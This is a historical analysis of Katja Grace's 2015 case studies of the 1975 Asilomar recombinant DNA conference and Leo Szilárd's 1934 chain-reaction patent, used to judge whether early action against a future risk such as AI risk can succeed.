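Grace wanted to learn whether the six features "are really so rare in successful endeavors", a smaller question that a study of one episode can answer. One clear success with all six would refute the claim that such efforts never work, and its details might be worth copying, but it would hardly change an estimate of how often they work.

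### The design of the 2015 reports

Grace's report on Szilárd follows the same plan as the one on Asilomar, covering the case's similarity to AI risk, the success of the effort, and any other lessons. Similarity and success have to be considered together, because we would learn little about AI from success on an easy, familiar problem, and a close match is of little use without knowing how it turned out. The other lessons could be anything that seemed useful, which for Asilomar included how easily scientists could delay research, how concrete the danger was before they took it seriously, and whether earlier research had improved their response.

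Grace used primary and secondary sources for both reports, with four interviews for Asilomar and, according to MIRI, two for Szilárd. When she interviewed Wellerstein, she asked whether Szilárd's actions had been obvious or reasonable and, to guard against relying on one expert, whether other scholars would accept his answers. He said that serious historians of science would not find his account terribly controversial, but that his interpretations were stronger than most. He also warned that many writers make Szilárd into a great visionary because it is a better story.

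Nobody had separately vetted the conclusions when MIRI published them. Readers of the Asilomar report can do some of the checking themselves, because its 179 endnotes fill 35 of the 67 pages and quote many of the sources at length, but they can't tell whether Grace left out passages that contradicted her conclusions. Many of the quotations come from a single history, Sheldon Krimsky's *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), and many others from her interviews with Baltimore and Berg, who had organised the conference and may remember it favourably.

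Grace discusses each feature and describes how well the case fits it. She does not turn her findings into a score, and she leaves the reader to decide how much each feature should count.

### Problems in applying the features

All six features are matters of degree. The definition of early action includes a number and the definition of complexity includes a benchmark, but the other four rely on words such as "relatively" and "very". Two careful readers of the same history could therefore disagree about whether an effort was novel.

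They might also disagree because they were judging different things. An entirely new laboratory organism can still call for familiar responses such as gloves, quarantine and hospital beds. Grace counted such responses as a reason to call the recombinant DNA problem less novel, although her definition mentions only the predicted event. Specificity likewise depends on which precaution is judged. The moratorium around Asilomar did little except delay experiments, while physical containment also protected people from natural germs.

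Scientific concern can change during an effort, so whether a case has this feature may depend on the year chosen. In 1934, hardly any physicists shared Szilárd's interest in a chain reaction. In 1939, after the discovery of fission, some agreed to withhold results, although Wellerstein told Grace that Enrico Fermi and other brilliant scientists still thought fission bombs too speculative to worry about much.

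The features also overlap. A problem unlike any before it leaves people with no record to consult, so they have to rely on complicated arguments that are unlikely to convince cautious scientists. Someone who acts very early will often meet all these difficulties at once. Treating the features as six separate reasons for pessimism could therefore overstate the difficulty. If each one independently halved the chance of success, an effort with all six would have one sixty-fourth of the chance of an effort with none. If they were all signs of the same ignorance about the future, the reduction might be much closer to a half.

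The features can favor different cases. AI Impacts thought Szilárd's secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940 was a better example than his patent because it was less broadly useful, but slightly worse because it came later. Without weights for the features, nobody can say which is the closer match to AI safety work.

The fifteen-year threshold applies to the date people predicted, whatever the actual date. Szilárd filed his patent eleven years before the first nuclear weapon, so he would fall short if only the actual date counted. AI Impacts thought he might well have expected such weapons to be at least fifteen years away when he filed, in which case he qualifies. Wellerstein was unsure how concrete a threat Szilárd had in mind. The rule also has the odd result that someone who prepares for a disaster she expects in five years has not taken early action, even if it arrives after thirty.

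The predicted date is still the right one for people deciding what to do now, because they have only their own forecasts to go by. But when nobody recorded a predicted date, it is easy to overestimate how far ahead people acted. AI Impacts considered it plausible that even Szilárd's secrecy campaign began fifteen years before the danger he expected. That is hard to believe, because the campaign was meant to keep research from Germany, and MIRI reported that he had predicted atomic bombs could play a critical part in the conflict with Germany then under way.

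The organisms feared from recombinant DNA never appeared, so Grace had no actual date to use. She had to work out from records and memories how far ahead the scientists of 1975 had been looking.

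## The 2015 Asilomar report: whether the conference was early action

The conference grew out of an unfinished cancer experiment. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began developing a way to copy DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, inside the bacterium *E. coli*. She planned to join the viral DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies as it multiplies. The bacteria would then produce enough viral DNA for her to study the role of its genes in tumours.

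### From one experiment to a moratorium

Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. The course's teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and that scientists were concerned it might cause cancer in humans too. *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped from the laboratory and settled there, they would keep copying tumour-virus DNA inside people and might spread through the population. Pollack later said he had worried about raising the infectious concentration of a tumour-virus gene "by a factor of a hundred million".

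Berg was annoyed and argued back, but when he consulted colleagues, most of them were critical too. David Baltimore, who advised him against the experiment, recalled that they thought the chance of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. Mertz needed less persuading, and said that even if the chance was only one in 10³⁰, she did not want to be responsible for that kind of danger. She gave up the project, and Berg suspended the whole line of work that winter.

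Grace writes that Pollack objected after Berg's laboratory had made the hybrid DNA, which she dates to 1972. Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) gives a more detailed chronology, in which Pollack objected before the hybrid existed. Berg's colleague David Jackson first joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in October 1971, four months after Pollack's telephone call, and the laboratory published the result in 1972. Nobody in the laboratory ever put the hybrid into a bacterium.

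In January 1973 Berg helped run a first, smaller conference at Asilomar on the dangers of working with tumour viruses. He told the audience that ignoring the hazards would be playing "Russian roulette". Francis Black of Yale replied to calls for caution that even if five or ten people died, the lives saved by cancer research might outweigh those deaths. Afterwards Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. According to Yi, all of them had been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

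By then hybrid DNA had become much easier to make. In 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the cut ends stick together. A researcher could cut two unrelated pieces with it, mix them and seal the joins with a second enzyme. Berg's earlier method had required many enzymes and rare skill, but he told Grace that the new one could be a high school experiment.

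Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used EcoRI to join two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* copied the combination. Cohen wanted to say nothing until they had published, but Boyer announced the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. His audience was excited, but some people immediately pointed out the hazards. The next morning the attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a study group and then, by a smaller majority, to make the request public. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the conference, wrote the letter. In it, published in *Science* that September, they warned that some hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public".

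The Academy asked Berg to form a committee. Before the committee met in April 1974, Boyer and Cohen, working with Berg's student John Morrow, had used the method to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*. Yi calls this experiment a catalyst for the moratorium because it suggested that bacteria could copy DNA from any source, including genes for toxins.

Berg and ten colleagues published their proposals in July 1974. They asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025). The first would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the second would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into plasmids or bacterial viruses. They asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" a third type, which joined animal DNA to these carriers, although Grace counts all three as delayed. They also called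 for an international meeting and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee. Many scientists disliked the moratorium, but Grace found that everyone observed it.

### The conference and the guidelines

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 140 scientists took part, along with lawyers and around fifteen journalists. Almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States.

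The organisers expected to lose a vote on their recommendations, so they planned not to hold one. But Sydney Brenner, who was one of the organisers, asked for a show of hands, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the document.

The participants agreed that most of the research should resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Some barriers were physical, and others were biological, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous for any facility then available.

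Turning the Asilomar agreement into rules took another sixteen months. An NIH committee produced a draft in July 1975, but forty-eight biologists complained that it lowered the agreed standards. The committee revised it, and on 23 June 1976, five years after Pollack's telephone call, NIH issued the final guidelines and made following them a condition of its funding.

### Novelty and scientific concern

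Grace judged the danger fairly novel, though less so than the danger from AI. Nature produces many harmless organisms and very few extremely dangerous ones, but that record was a weak guide to what a laboratory would produce. Researchers were working with an odd selection of organisms, including cancer viruses, and could now combine species that do not naturally exchange genes. But there were some precedents. Microbiologists had made mutants for years and found them feeble, and people had seen what can happen when a species arrives suddenly on a new continent. Even the familiar part of the problem was unsolved, since scientists had hardly begun to deal with natural germs in laboratories. Grace thought the outcomes feared from AI were themselves strange, such as total unemployment and government by non-humans.

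Asilomar clearly lacked the second feature, low scientific concern. Krimsky wrote that the signatures on the moratorium letter read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Three of the five conference organisers went on to win Nobel Prizes (Baltimore later in 1975, Berg in 1980 and Brenner in 2002). Eminent scientists were also among the opponents. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon turned against it. By Cohen's account, he voted against the organisers at Asilomar, as did Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, whom Berg had consulted in 1971 before suspending his own experiments.

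Berg told Grace that the members of his committee privately thought the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that none of them could say the risk was zero. So whether this feature is present may depend on whether we ask what scientists believe or what they are willing to do. The famous scientists' concern is also weak evidence about the rest of the field. Cobb notes that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate. Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with Watson, told a friend privately that he would be reluctant to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, but he refused for decades to discuss the subject in public. Still, leading researchers did raise the alarm and organise the response, whereas Grace observed in 2015 that AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk.

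### Speculative arguments about the danger

Before the conference, scientists wrote to one another about what might go wrong, and Grace quotes summaries of several letters as evidence that the risk was hard to judge. The biologist Ananda Chakrabarty hoped to make gut bacteria able to digest cellulose, so that hungry people could get calories from fibrous plants. Roy Curtiss pointed out that undigested fibre keeps the bowel healthy, so if such bacteria spread, they might increase bowel disease, including cancer, and shorten people's lives. Allan Campbell of Stanford considered what would happen if nitrogen-fixing genes got into organisms that normally lack them. He thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, but would be so large that a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less significant.

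Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, argued that the research could endanger only laboratory workers. He reasoned that new combinations of DNA arise in nature all the time, even in the human gut, so any laboratory combination with an advantage over ordinary bacteria would already be widespread. Davis was right that DNA moves between organisms in nature, but according to Grace, scientists did not know this at the time of Asilomar. His argument also works only for combinations that have already arisen in nature.

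Grace concluded that the prediction was complex, but she could not say whether it was more or less complex than predictions about AI. Boyer recalled that most participants arrived at Asilomar knowing little about infectious disease.

### Narrow precautions and limited feedback

The moratorium was the most specific precaution, and it delayed research. Watson complained that he had to wait a couple of years to do the experiments he wanted. The conference had some value beyond addressing risk, since the organisers included scientific talks. Berg said they did so partly because scientists would have been bored by a meeting about risk alone.

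Physical containment was more broadly useful, because the new techniques had attracted biochemists who had never handled germs. They sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth, and experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain. Grace thought people at the time could probably have foreseen that better habits would be worth having anyway. Berg's antibody tests make that seem almost certain. She called the overall response fairly specific, with laboratory safety as the major exception. She found AI work hard to compare because it is also mixed. Basic research on decision theory might be valuable even if AI were harmless, but a method for containing a dangerous system would not be.

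Feedback was scarce because scientists might not be able to retrieve a microbe after its release. Berg told Grace, "You can't make a local change." Grace also found no strong example of anything the scientists could have measured along the way to tell whether the danger was falling.

Her judgment that feedback was low fits the hazard better than the response. The participants at Asilomar planned to keep adjusting the rules rather than treat them as a single attempt. The conference statement, which Peterson (2010) reprints in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, recommends strict standards at first and changes as methods improve and estimates of the risk change. Scientists could learn from each harmless experiment that the danger was smaller than they had feared, but not whether their precautions would have stopped a dangerous organism,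 which is the feedback that matters most to someone designing precautions.

### Immediate risks and excluded subjects

Grace found little evidence that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for a danger fifteen years away. The experiments that prompted the conference were already feasible, and some were waiting to begin. Baltimore told her that participants had not spent much time on dangers five or more years off because they were busy with what was already possible. Berg remembered discussion of the more distant future, but it was about benefits such as gene therapy and crops that would need no fertiliser. Church did not think people there had been very concerned about risks decades ahead. Baltimore and Berg were recalling events from forty years earlier, and Church had not attended. But Baltimore and Berg had no obvious reason to understate their foresight, and Krimsky, a critic of the conference,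 also complained that it focused narrowly on experiments the participants wanted to do.

The documents support the same conclusion. Even the category of experiments too dangerous to perform included some that were already feasible. The participants also expected the risks to look smaller as they learned more, so they had little reason to prepare for worse ones later. The best contrary evidence is the conference statement's warning that serious problems may arise "in the longer term" from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. Grace doubted that "the longer term" meant fifteen years. The drug company Eli Lilly, a major insulin producer, had sent someone to the conference, and trials of insulin from recombinant DNA began in 1980. Baltimore recalled that some predictions of progress had been too optimistic, so scientists may have expected such products even sooner.

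The organisers deliberately kept two longer-term concerns off the agenda: human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique. Baltimore announced this at the opening session. Berg told Grace that participants had felt they had no control over germ warfare. Baltimore said they had not felt qualified to settle moral questions for everybody else. One working group nevertheless wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest potential hazard, and urged governments to ban it by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference, and Baltimore wrote to the US government's arms control agency to ask whether the convention would prohibit such work. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar. Church thought the participants should have been worrying about deliberate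 misuse all along.

### Whether anyone saw the technique coming

Grace also asked whether less visible work years earlier had contributed to the conference. She found no sign that anyone had foreseen recombinant DNA technology many years ahead. Baltimore said the new methods had completely surprised him and that he knew of nobody who had predicted them. Singer wrote in 1975 that nobody could have predicted that enzymes such as EcoRI would let researchers join DNA in a test tube.

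Historians have since found some earlier warnings, but none that changes this finding much. Yi recounts that in November 1969 Peter Lobban, another Stanford graduate student, proposed joining genes from different organisms and using bacteria to make human hormones. He was right, but he wrote less than four years before Boyer's announcement, and his proposal was about the method's uses rather than its risks.

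People had been discussing human genetic engineering for much longer. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) traces the debate to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the geneticist Hermann Muller discussed altering individual human genes, though he doubted it would work. The debate reached some of the people involved in Asilomar. Mertz had heard in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that genetic engineering might be misused. In 1970 Singer had dinner with the bioethicist Leon Kass, who afterwards suggested drawing attention to ethical problems by writing to a journal. Three years later she wrote to *Science*, although Grace could not tell whether his advice had influenced her. Earlier discussion of ethics may therefore have made scientists more ready to worry, but it was not preparation for the accidental release of a dangerous microbe. The organisers also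 excluded human genetic engineering from the conference.

Asilomar is therefore a poor example of long-range foresight. The scientists acted before anyone was hurt, and Pollack objected before the first hybrid molecule existed, so they deserve part of their reputation for acting in advance. But they were responding to experiments that they or their colleagues were about to do. The case can help show how scientists behave when a possible danger is close and the leaders of their field take it seriously, but even if the precautions worked well, it cannot show that action taken fifteen years ahead can succeed.

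Grace gave her verdicts in words, which the table shortens.

| Feature | Did Asilomar have it? | Grace's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Largely, but less than AI risk | The organisms would be new, but mutants and introduced species offered precedents |
| Low scientific concern | No | Leading molecular biologists raised the alarm, though others disagreed |
| Complex prediction | Yes | The arguments were speculative and crossed several fields |
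| Specificity of solution | Mostly | The moratorium had little other use, but better laboratory safety did |
| Low feedback | Yes | A release might be irreversible, and there was no clear way to measure progress |
| Early action | No | The dangerous experiments were already feasible, and nobody seems to have planned fifteen years ahead |

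## The 2015 Asilomar report: whether the precautions worked

The microbes that scientists feared in 1975 never appeared, so the Asilomar precautions did not save anyone from them. Grace thought this did not settle whether the fear had been reasonable or whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger.

### The safety record

According to Berg, scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments by 2004, with no documented harm to public health. If 100 million experiments had each had a one-in-a-million chance of starting an epidemic, there should have been about 100 epidemics. Special precautions cannot explain most of this record, because by 1995 NIH had relaxed its rules so far that they no longer covered most of the experiments.

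The record is less informative about the most dangerous organisms. Berg told Grace that anyone who wanted to clone "really nasty things" needed special equipment and facilities, and that few people did such work. Church thought a serious accident was possible but very unlikely, because a researcher would have to make a dangerous organism and release it, both by mistake, and the organism would have to survive in the wild. He knew of one unpleasant surprise, a modified mousepox virus that turned out to be worse than the original when its makers had expected it to be milder.

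The organisers kept deliberate misuse off the agenda, and the participants spent four days on a different danger, which proved close to non-existent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, outsiders learned that its scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer biological weapons. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the secret programme had recently begun when the conference met, and that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it.

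### Whether the fear was reasonable

Twenty-five years later, Berg said the organisers had overestimated the risks, but that prudence was sensible because they had no data. He told Grace that many of his colleagues now think they should have known better, since microbes take up foreign DNA all the time in nature. Watson came to see the whole exercise as a mistake. The astronomer Martin Rees thought the moratorium soon looked too cautious but had not been unwise, because the scientists were uncertain of the risk when they agreed to it.

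Grace suspected that some of these people were asking whether scientists in 1975 had reasoned badly from what they knew, while others were asking whether those scientists had been slow to find out more. Microbes swap DNA in nature, but nobody had established this by 1975, so it could support only the second criticism. She also doubted that modern scientists are better judges of the matter, since they have forty more years of discoveries but no more general skill at reasoning. She tentatively sided with the scientists of 1975 because most of them seem to have thought the concern worth acting on. This is weak evidence, because many of them also wanted to set their own rules to keep the government from imposing stricter ones.

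A precaution can be right even if the danger never appears. Suppose that in 1975 the research had a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing a microbe that would kill a million people. Multiplying the deaths by the chance gives an expected loss of 100 lives. A precaution that halved the chance would save 50 lives on average, so it would be worth taking if the delay to medical research caused fewer than 50 deaths. Even without the precaution, there would be a 99.99 per cent chance that the microbe never appeared, so its absence could not show that the precaution was a mistake.

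The same calculation can count against a precaution. If the chance of a million deaths was one in 100 million, halving it would save 0.005 lives on average, and almost any delay to useful research would do more harm. With Mertz's figure of one in 10³⁰, the expected loss is far less than a trillionth of a life. Baltimore and Berg argued that nobody could call the risk zero, but that is true of nearly everything people do. They needed to know whether the chance was nearer to one in 10,000 or one in 100 million, and they had no data to settle the question. The later record shows that low estimates were closer to the truth, but it doesn't show that anyone had good grounds for choosing them at the time.

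Singer maintained that the participants had considered probabilities. In a 2001 article that Peterson quotes, she wrote that they had judged some experiments to be essentially no problem because harm was so unlikely, and had reserved strict containment or a ban for others. She contrasted this with versions of the precautionary principle that require virtual certainty that a technology is safe, which no scientist can provide.

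### What the scientists set out to do

The scientists achieved most of their immediate aims. Grace reports that everyone observed the moratorium, but her sources for this are Berg and Singer, two of the conference organisers. NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended. NIH also kept revising its guidelines, as the participants had planned, and had done so nearly thirty times by 2010.

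The disabled bacteria were a partial failure. Roy Curtiss and others removed genes that *E. coli* needs to make certain nutrients, so that the bacteria would starve if they escaped into a sewer, where no researcher would supply those nutrients. But ordinary *E. coli* in sewers and the human gut still make the nutrients, and can release them to the disabled strain when they burst.

Church and his colleagues tested this many years later by breaking open wild *E. coli* in the presence of the disabled strains, which survived. His group had developed a rival method of disabling bacteria, so it had a reason to look for faults in the old one, but the experiment is simple enough for others to check. The result matters because Berg thought the idea of a crippled host had done a great deal to win over the conference. Brenner brought the idea to the meeting as a way to continue experiments while making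 an escape much less likely. It did reduce the risk, but by less than people at the conference expected.

### If the danger had been real

Grace imagined two scenarios in which the research was dangerous. In the first, the scientists would have had the same evidence as they did in 1975 and taken the same precautions, but the true risk would have been near the top of the range they thought plausible. Containment has proved useful against natural germs, so it would probably have helped against engineered ones, but nobody knows how much.

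How much the precautions needed to help depends on the harm. Grace supposed that organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and that elaborate procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures cut outbreaks from twelve a year to six, which halves the harm. If the first escape destroys civilisation, the procedures only raise the average time until that happens from one month to two. If escapes happen at random, laboratories would have to make them more than a thousand times rarer than once a month to have a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one.

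This gloomy result depends on escapes being frequent. When they are rare, a precaution that stops half of them removes nearly half the risk of having one. If escapes happen about once in a thousand years, for example, halving the rate reduces the chance of at least one in the next century from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent.

To judge Asilomar, we would therefore need to know how often organisms escaped from laboratories that followed the guidelines. Grace suggested counting escapes of harmless organisms, but left this outside the scope of her project. The data may be poor. Krimsky wrote that no laboratory surveillance programmes had checked whether workers were becoming infected. Baltimore also did not know whether the precautions would have averted a disaster. He suggested taking specific scenarios and asking which safeguards would have stopped each one.

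In Grace's other case, the scientists look more closely at the research and find it much more alarming than they expected. If only some experiments had looked worse, they could have moved those into a stricter class or forbidden them, as they did with a few. They could not easily have produced stronger barriers than the strictest they already had. If most of the field had looked too dangerous, they would have had to stop it indefinitely, and we can infer little about whether they would have done so from their temporary pause on a few types of experiment. Grace thought it unclear whether a shared sense of moderate danger, without strong evidence, would have overcome the pressure to continue.

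The 1974 moratorium letter offers some evidence for her doubt. It was milder about joining animal DNA to bacterial carriers than about the other experiments, partly because the committee was considering what colleagues would accept. Baltimore later explained that the arguments against the animal DNA experiments were vaguer and more convoluted, and that the committee would have had "much more difficulty getting the statement accepted" if it had taken a strong line on them.

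### The critics and the organisers

Berg, Watson and Singer all remarked that scientists tended to worry less about their own experiments than about other people's. The reason may have been innocent, since people know their own work best, but Grace thought that discussion among experts should then have settled the disagreements quickly. Perhaps the scientists judged their own work correctly and worried too much about everyone else's, which would fit the later safety record. Pollack gave the less flattering explanation that "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work. He said that if he had been using the technique himself, he would probably have found a reason not to worry.

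Krimsky thought the choice of participants made this bias harder to correct. Most came from fields that would benefit from the research. Few worked in the health sciences, and nobody represented environmental interests. He suggested that the organisers could have asked professional associations for experts in infectious disease, or put out an open call for papers on the risks, but were afraid of losing control of the issue.

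The organisers also worried about how disagreement would look. Members of the working group on plasmids complained that the draft statement overlooked much of their work and put the strictest prohibitions on people who worked with microorganisms. Richard Novick, the group's chairman, wanted to publish its whole report, but the organisers refused because it might look like a minority report. According to Krimsky, Baltimore had warned that if the scientists could not agree, others would decide the issue for them. The organisers kept editing the conference statement after the vote, and the biologist Robert Sinsheimer thought the final version differed in several significant respects from the one approved.

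Cohen and Boyer complained of the opposite, that the conference was too alarmed. Boyer called it a nightmare of accusations and shouting, and said he could not sleep. Cohen said it had become a sort of witch hunt and that people who disagreed were afraid to say so. If he was right, the show of hands is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, but the group might also have accepted stricter measures than it chose. Neither man was disinterested. Cobb reports that their universities had secretly moved to patent a key genetic engineering technique, and that Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out then, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

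Some of the informal pressure among scientists was against caution. Before the moratorium, Andrew Lewis had a hybrid of SV40 and a virus that causes respiratory disease, and he hesitated to send it to other laboratories because it might be dangerous. In Krimsky's account, Watson confronted him over coffee at a workshop, accused him of conspiring to keep the virus from other researchers, and threatened to complain to the director of NIH, *Science* and Congress.

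The organisers' best defence is that they raised the alarm about their own field and accepted a delay against their interests. Peterson records that Berg wrote in 2001 that the public had seen prompt action and open deliberation. Berg and Baltimore also defended the narrow agenda, because they thought the conference succeeded by dealing with scientific questions that the participants were competent to answer. Berg recalled later meetings on embryonic stem cells at which people argued about when life begins and could not agree on anything.

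This explains how the participants reached agreement, but it does not answer Krimsky's complaint that they had left out important parts of the problem. The historian Susan Wright, whom Peterson also quotes, went further and called it a myth that most scientists under competitive pressure can judge their own work dispassionately. She also said that NIH had dismantled its controls about five years later without adequate knowledge of the hazards. The long safety record since then makes that decision look good, but the evidence for it at the time may have been weaker than that record suggests.

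### Why scientists accepted the rules

The guidelines got much of their force from funders' power over grants. Baltimore told Grace that NIH then provided more than 90 per cent of the research funds, and that private funders such as the American Cancer Society also required grant-holders to comply. But everyone had observed the moratorium when no funder was enforcing it, so a short pause did not require the threat of losing a grant.

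Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, and many critics expected them to take advantage of this. Berg said the companies followed the guidelines more carefully than almost any university did. Their laboratories and factories were in residential areas, and he thought neighbours would have picketed and shut down any company caught ignoring the rules. Companies could also afford secure buildings more easily than universities could.

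Berg thought the turning point of the conference came on the last evening, when lawyers spoke about what would happen if somebody got hurt. One of them, the law professor Roger Dworkin, had heard about the meeting and asked Berg to let him speak. He explained that researchers could be liable for injuries and that the Department of Labor could inspect their laboratories. This was elementary to a lawyer, but he found it shocked the scientists. According to Peterson, he also gave them a reason to act by telling them that the law usually respects expert groups that regulate themselves. By the next morning, most people felt they could not leave without making recommendations. Sinsheimer was disappointed that the scientists seemed to care more about lawsuits than about the people who might get cancer.

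Berg believed the press also helped. Journalists could join the discussions and only had to wait until the conference ended to publish, which made it hard to portray the event as a secret meeting. Rees thought the field's small size had made a voluntary agreement possible, and that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make one much harder to reach today. Others pointed to the earlier conference on tumour viruses, the political activism of the Vietnam War years, and *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's 1969 novel about a lethal microbe.

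Most of these explanations come from people who took part, and one successful conference cannot show which factors were necessary. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the lawyer Hank Greely defined an Asilomar as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium until they can meet to sort out the issues. He could find only a couple of examples, and thought it impossible to conclude anything from them about how well the process works. Berg doubted that the process would work as well again. The public had first heard about recombinant DNA from the scientists researching it, who settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He thought newer disputes were too entangled with money, religion and ethics.

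### The side effects

Better laboratory safety may have been the most valuable result because, as Church told Grace, natural germs were more dangerous than any recombinant form of them. He also thought experiments like Berg's probably didn't need the fancier facilities.

Berg believed that the scientists had gained the public's trust, but plenty of suspicion remained. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned recombinant DNA research for three months and later extended the ban to six. It also set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The activist group Science for the People sued NIH for issuing the guidelines without an environmental impact statement.

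Congress never passed a law on the research, and many accounts credit Asilomar with this. But Berg remembered that Congress had been moving towards a prohibition after the guidelines came out, and he thought the threat disappeared because the first sale of shares in Genentech, an early biotechnology company, made a ban look expensive. If he was right, self-regulation may have only held off legislation until the profits became obvious. Grace pointed out that avoiding legislation was good for the scientists, but was good for society only if scientists were the right people to regulate the work.

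Baltimore thought the conference had one harmful effect. It drew attention away from natural germs as weapons, although they probably remained more effective than engineered ones. The experience also soured some scientists on public debate. An official at the National Science Foundation recalled Singer saying that she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years.

### Reassessments in 2025

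In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the original conference. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told Michigan Public (2025) that it had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in many different ways. At the start of the new meeting, about 75 participants gathered on the beach and symbolically buried the old one by throwing sand into a pit, according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

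The later meeting did not produce a single agreed statement, which had been the main achievement of the 1975 meeting. Cobb, who attended, says it covered five broad themes, including biological weapons and synthetic cells, and produced nearly thirty draft documents. The organisers published any that a tenth of the participants supported. Twenty-seven qualified, and the organisers called them "entreaties" so that people could sign without agreeing with every detail. Cobb concluded that the 1975 meeting could end with a vote because it had one limited aim. That supports Berg and Baltimore's case for a narrow agenda, though the later meeting was not trying to write rules for a particular set of experiments.

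One criticism in 2025 was that the 1975 precautions equated physical containment with safety. An organiser of the discussions on engineered organisms outside the laboratory makes this argument in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*. The approach made sense for a microbe nobody wanted to release, but it gives little guidance about crops or bacteria designed to live in the open. At the meeting, Cobb heard someone ask whether the US Environmental Protection Agency had a framework for measuring the environmental risks of such organisms, and the answer was no.

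Berg had counted public trust as one of the main gains. An essay in *Science*, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, granted that self-regulation can win scientists some autonomy in the short run but argued that it had eventually produced distrust. Both claims could be true at different times, but neither rests on a comparison with what would have happened if the government had written the rules.

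The NIH advisory committee that grew out of the 1974 letter lasted, in various forms, for half a century. It had long since shifted to overseeing gene therapy when NIH turned it into the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee in 2019. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services ended it in June 2025 to cut costs. The committee's charter, reproduced in NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, put its annual cost at about $440,000, including staff.

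NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) set aside time at the committee's last session, on 29 September, to recognise its accomplishments. A former member said the government was closing its eyes to the technological future. But the department ended 75 advisory committees that year, 49 of them at NIH, so the closure was hardly a considered judgement on what the scientists had started in 1975.

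## The 2015 Szilárd report: the secret patent of 1934

Szilárd acted much further ahead of the danger than the scientists at Asilomar. He applied for his patent in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, which makes atomic bombs possible.

By the early 1930s, people had been talking about atomic explosives for three decades. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1903 called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a detonator. In 1919 the engineer Charles Parsons warned that radium could release 2.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. But nobody knew how to release this energy on demand. Soddy pointed out that a radioactive atom, unlike a molecule in a chemical explosive, does not set off the next one when it breaks up. Physicists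 could split light nuclei by firing charged particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine".

Szilárd thought of a way round both problems that autumn, soon after fleeing Germany for England. The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could enter two more nuclei and release four, and so on. After eighty doublings, one neutron would have become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

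### What the patent described

A small piece of such an element would not sustain the reaction, because too many neutrons would escape through its surface. In a draft of the patent specification, *Transmutation of chemical elements*, Szilárd worked out how large the piece had to be. He treated the neutrons as something like a gas that spreads through a spherical layer and multiplies as it goes:

D · d²(rs)/dr² + A · rs = 0

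Here s is the density of neutrons at a distance r from the centre. D = aw/3 describes how fast the neutrons spread, and A = w/(fa) describes how fast they multiply. In both formulas, w is the neutrons' speed and a is the average distance they travel between collisions. f is the average number of collisions it takes to produce one new neutron.

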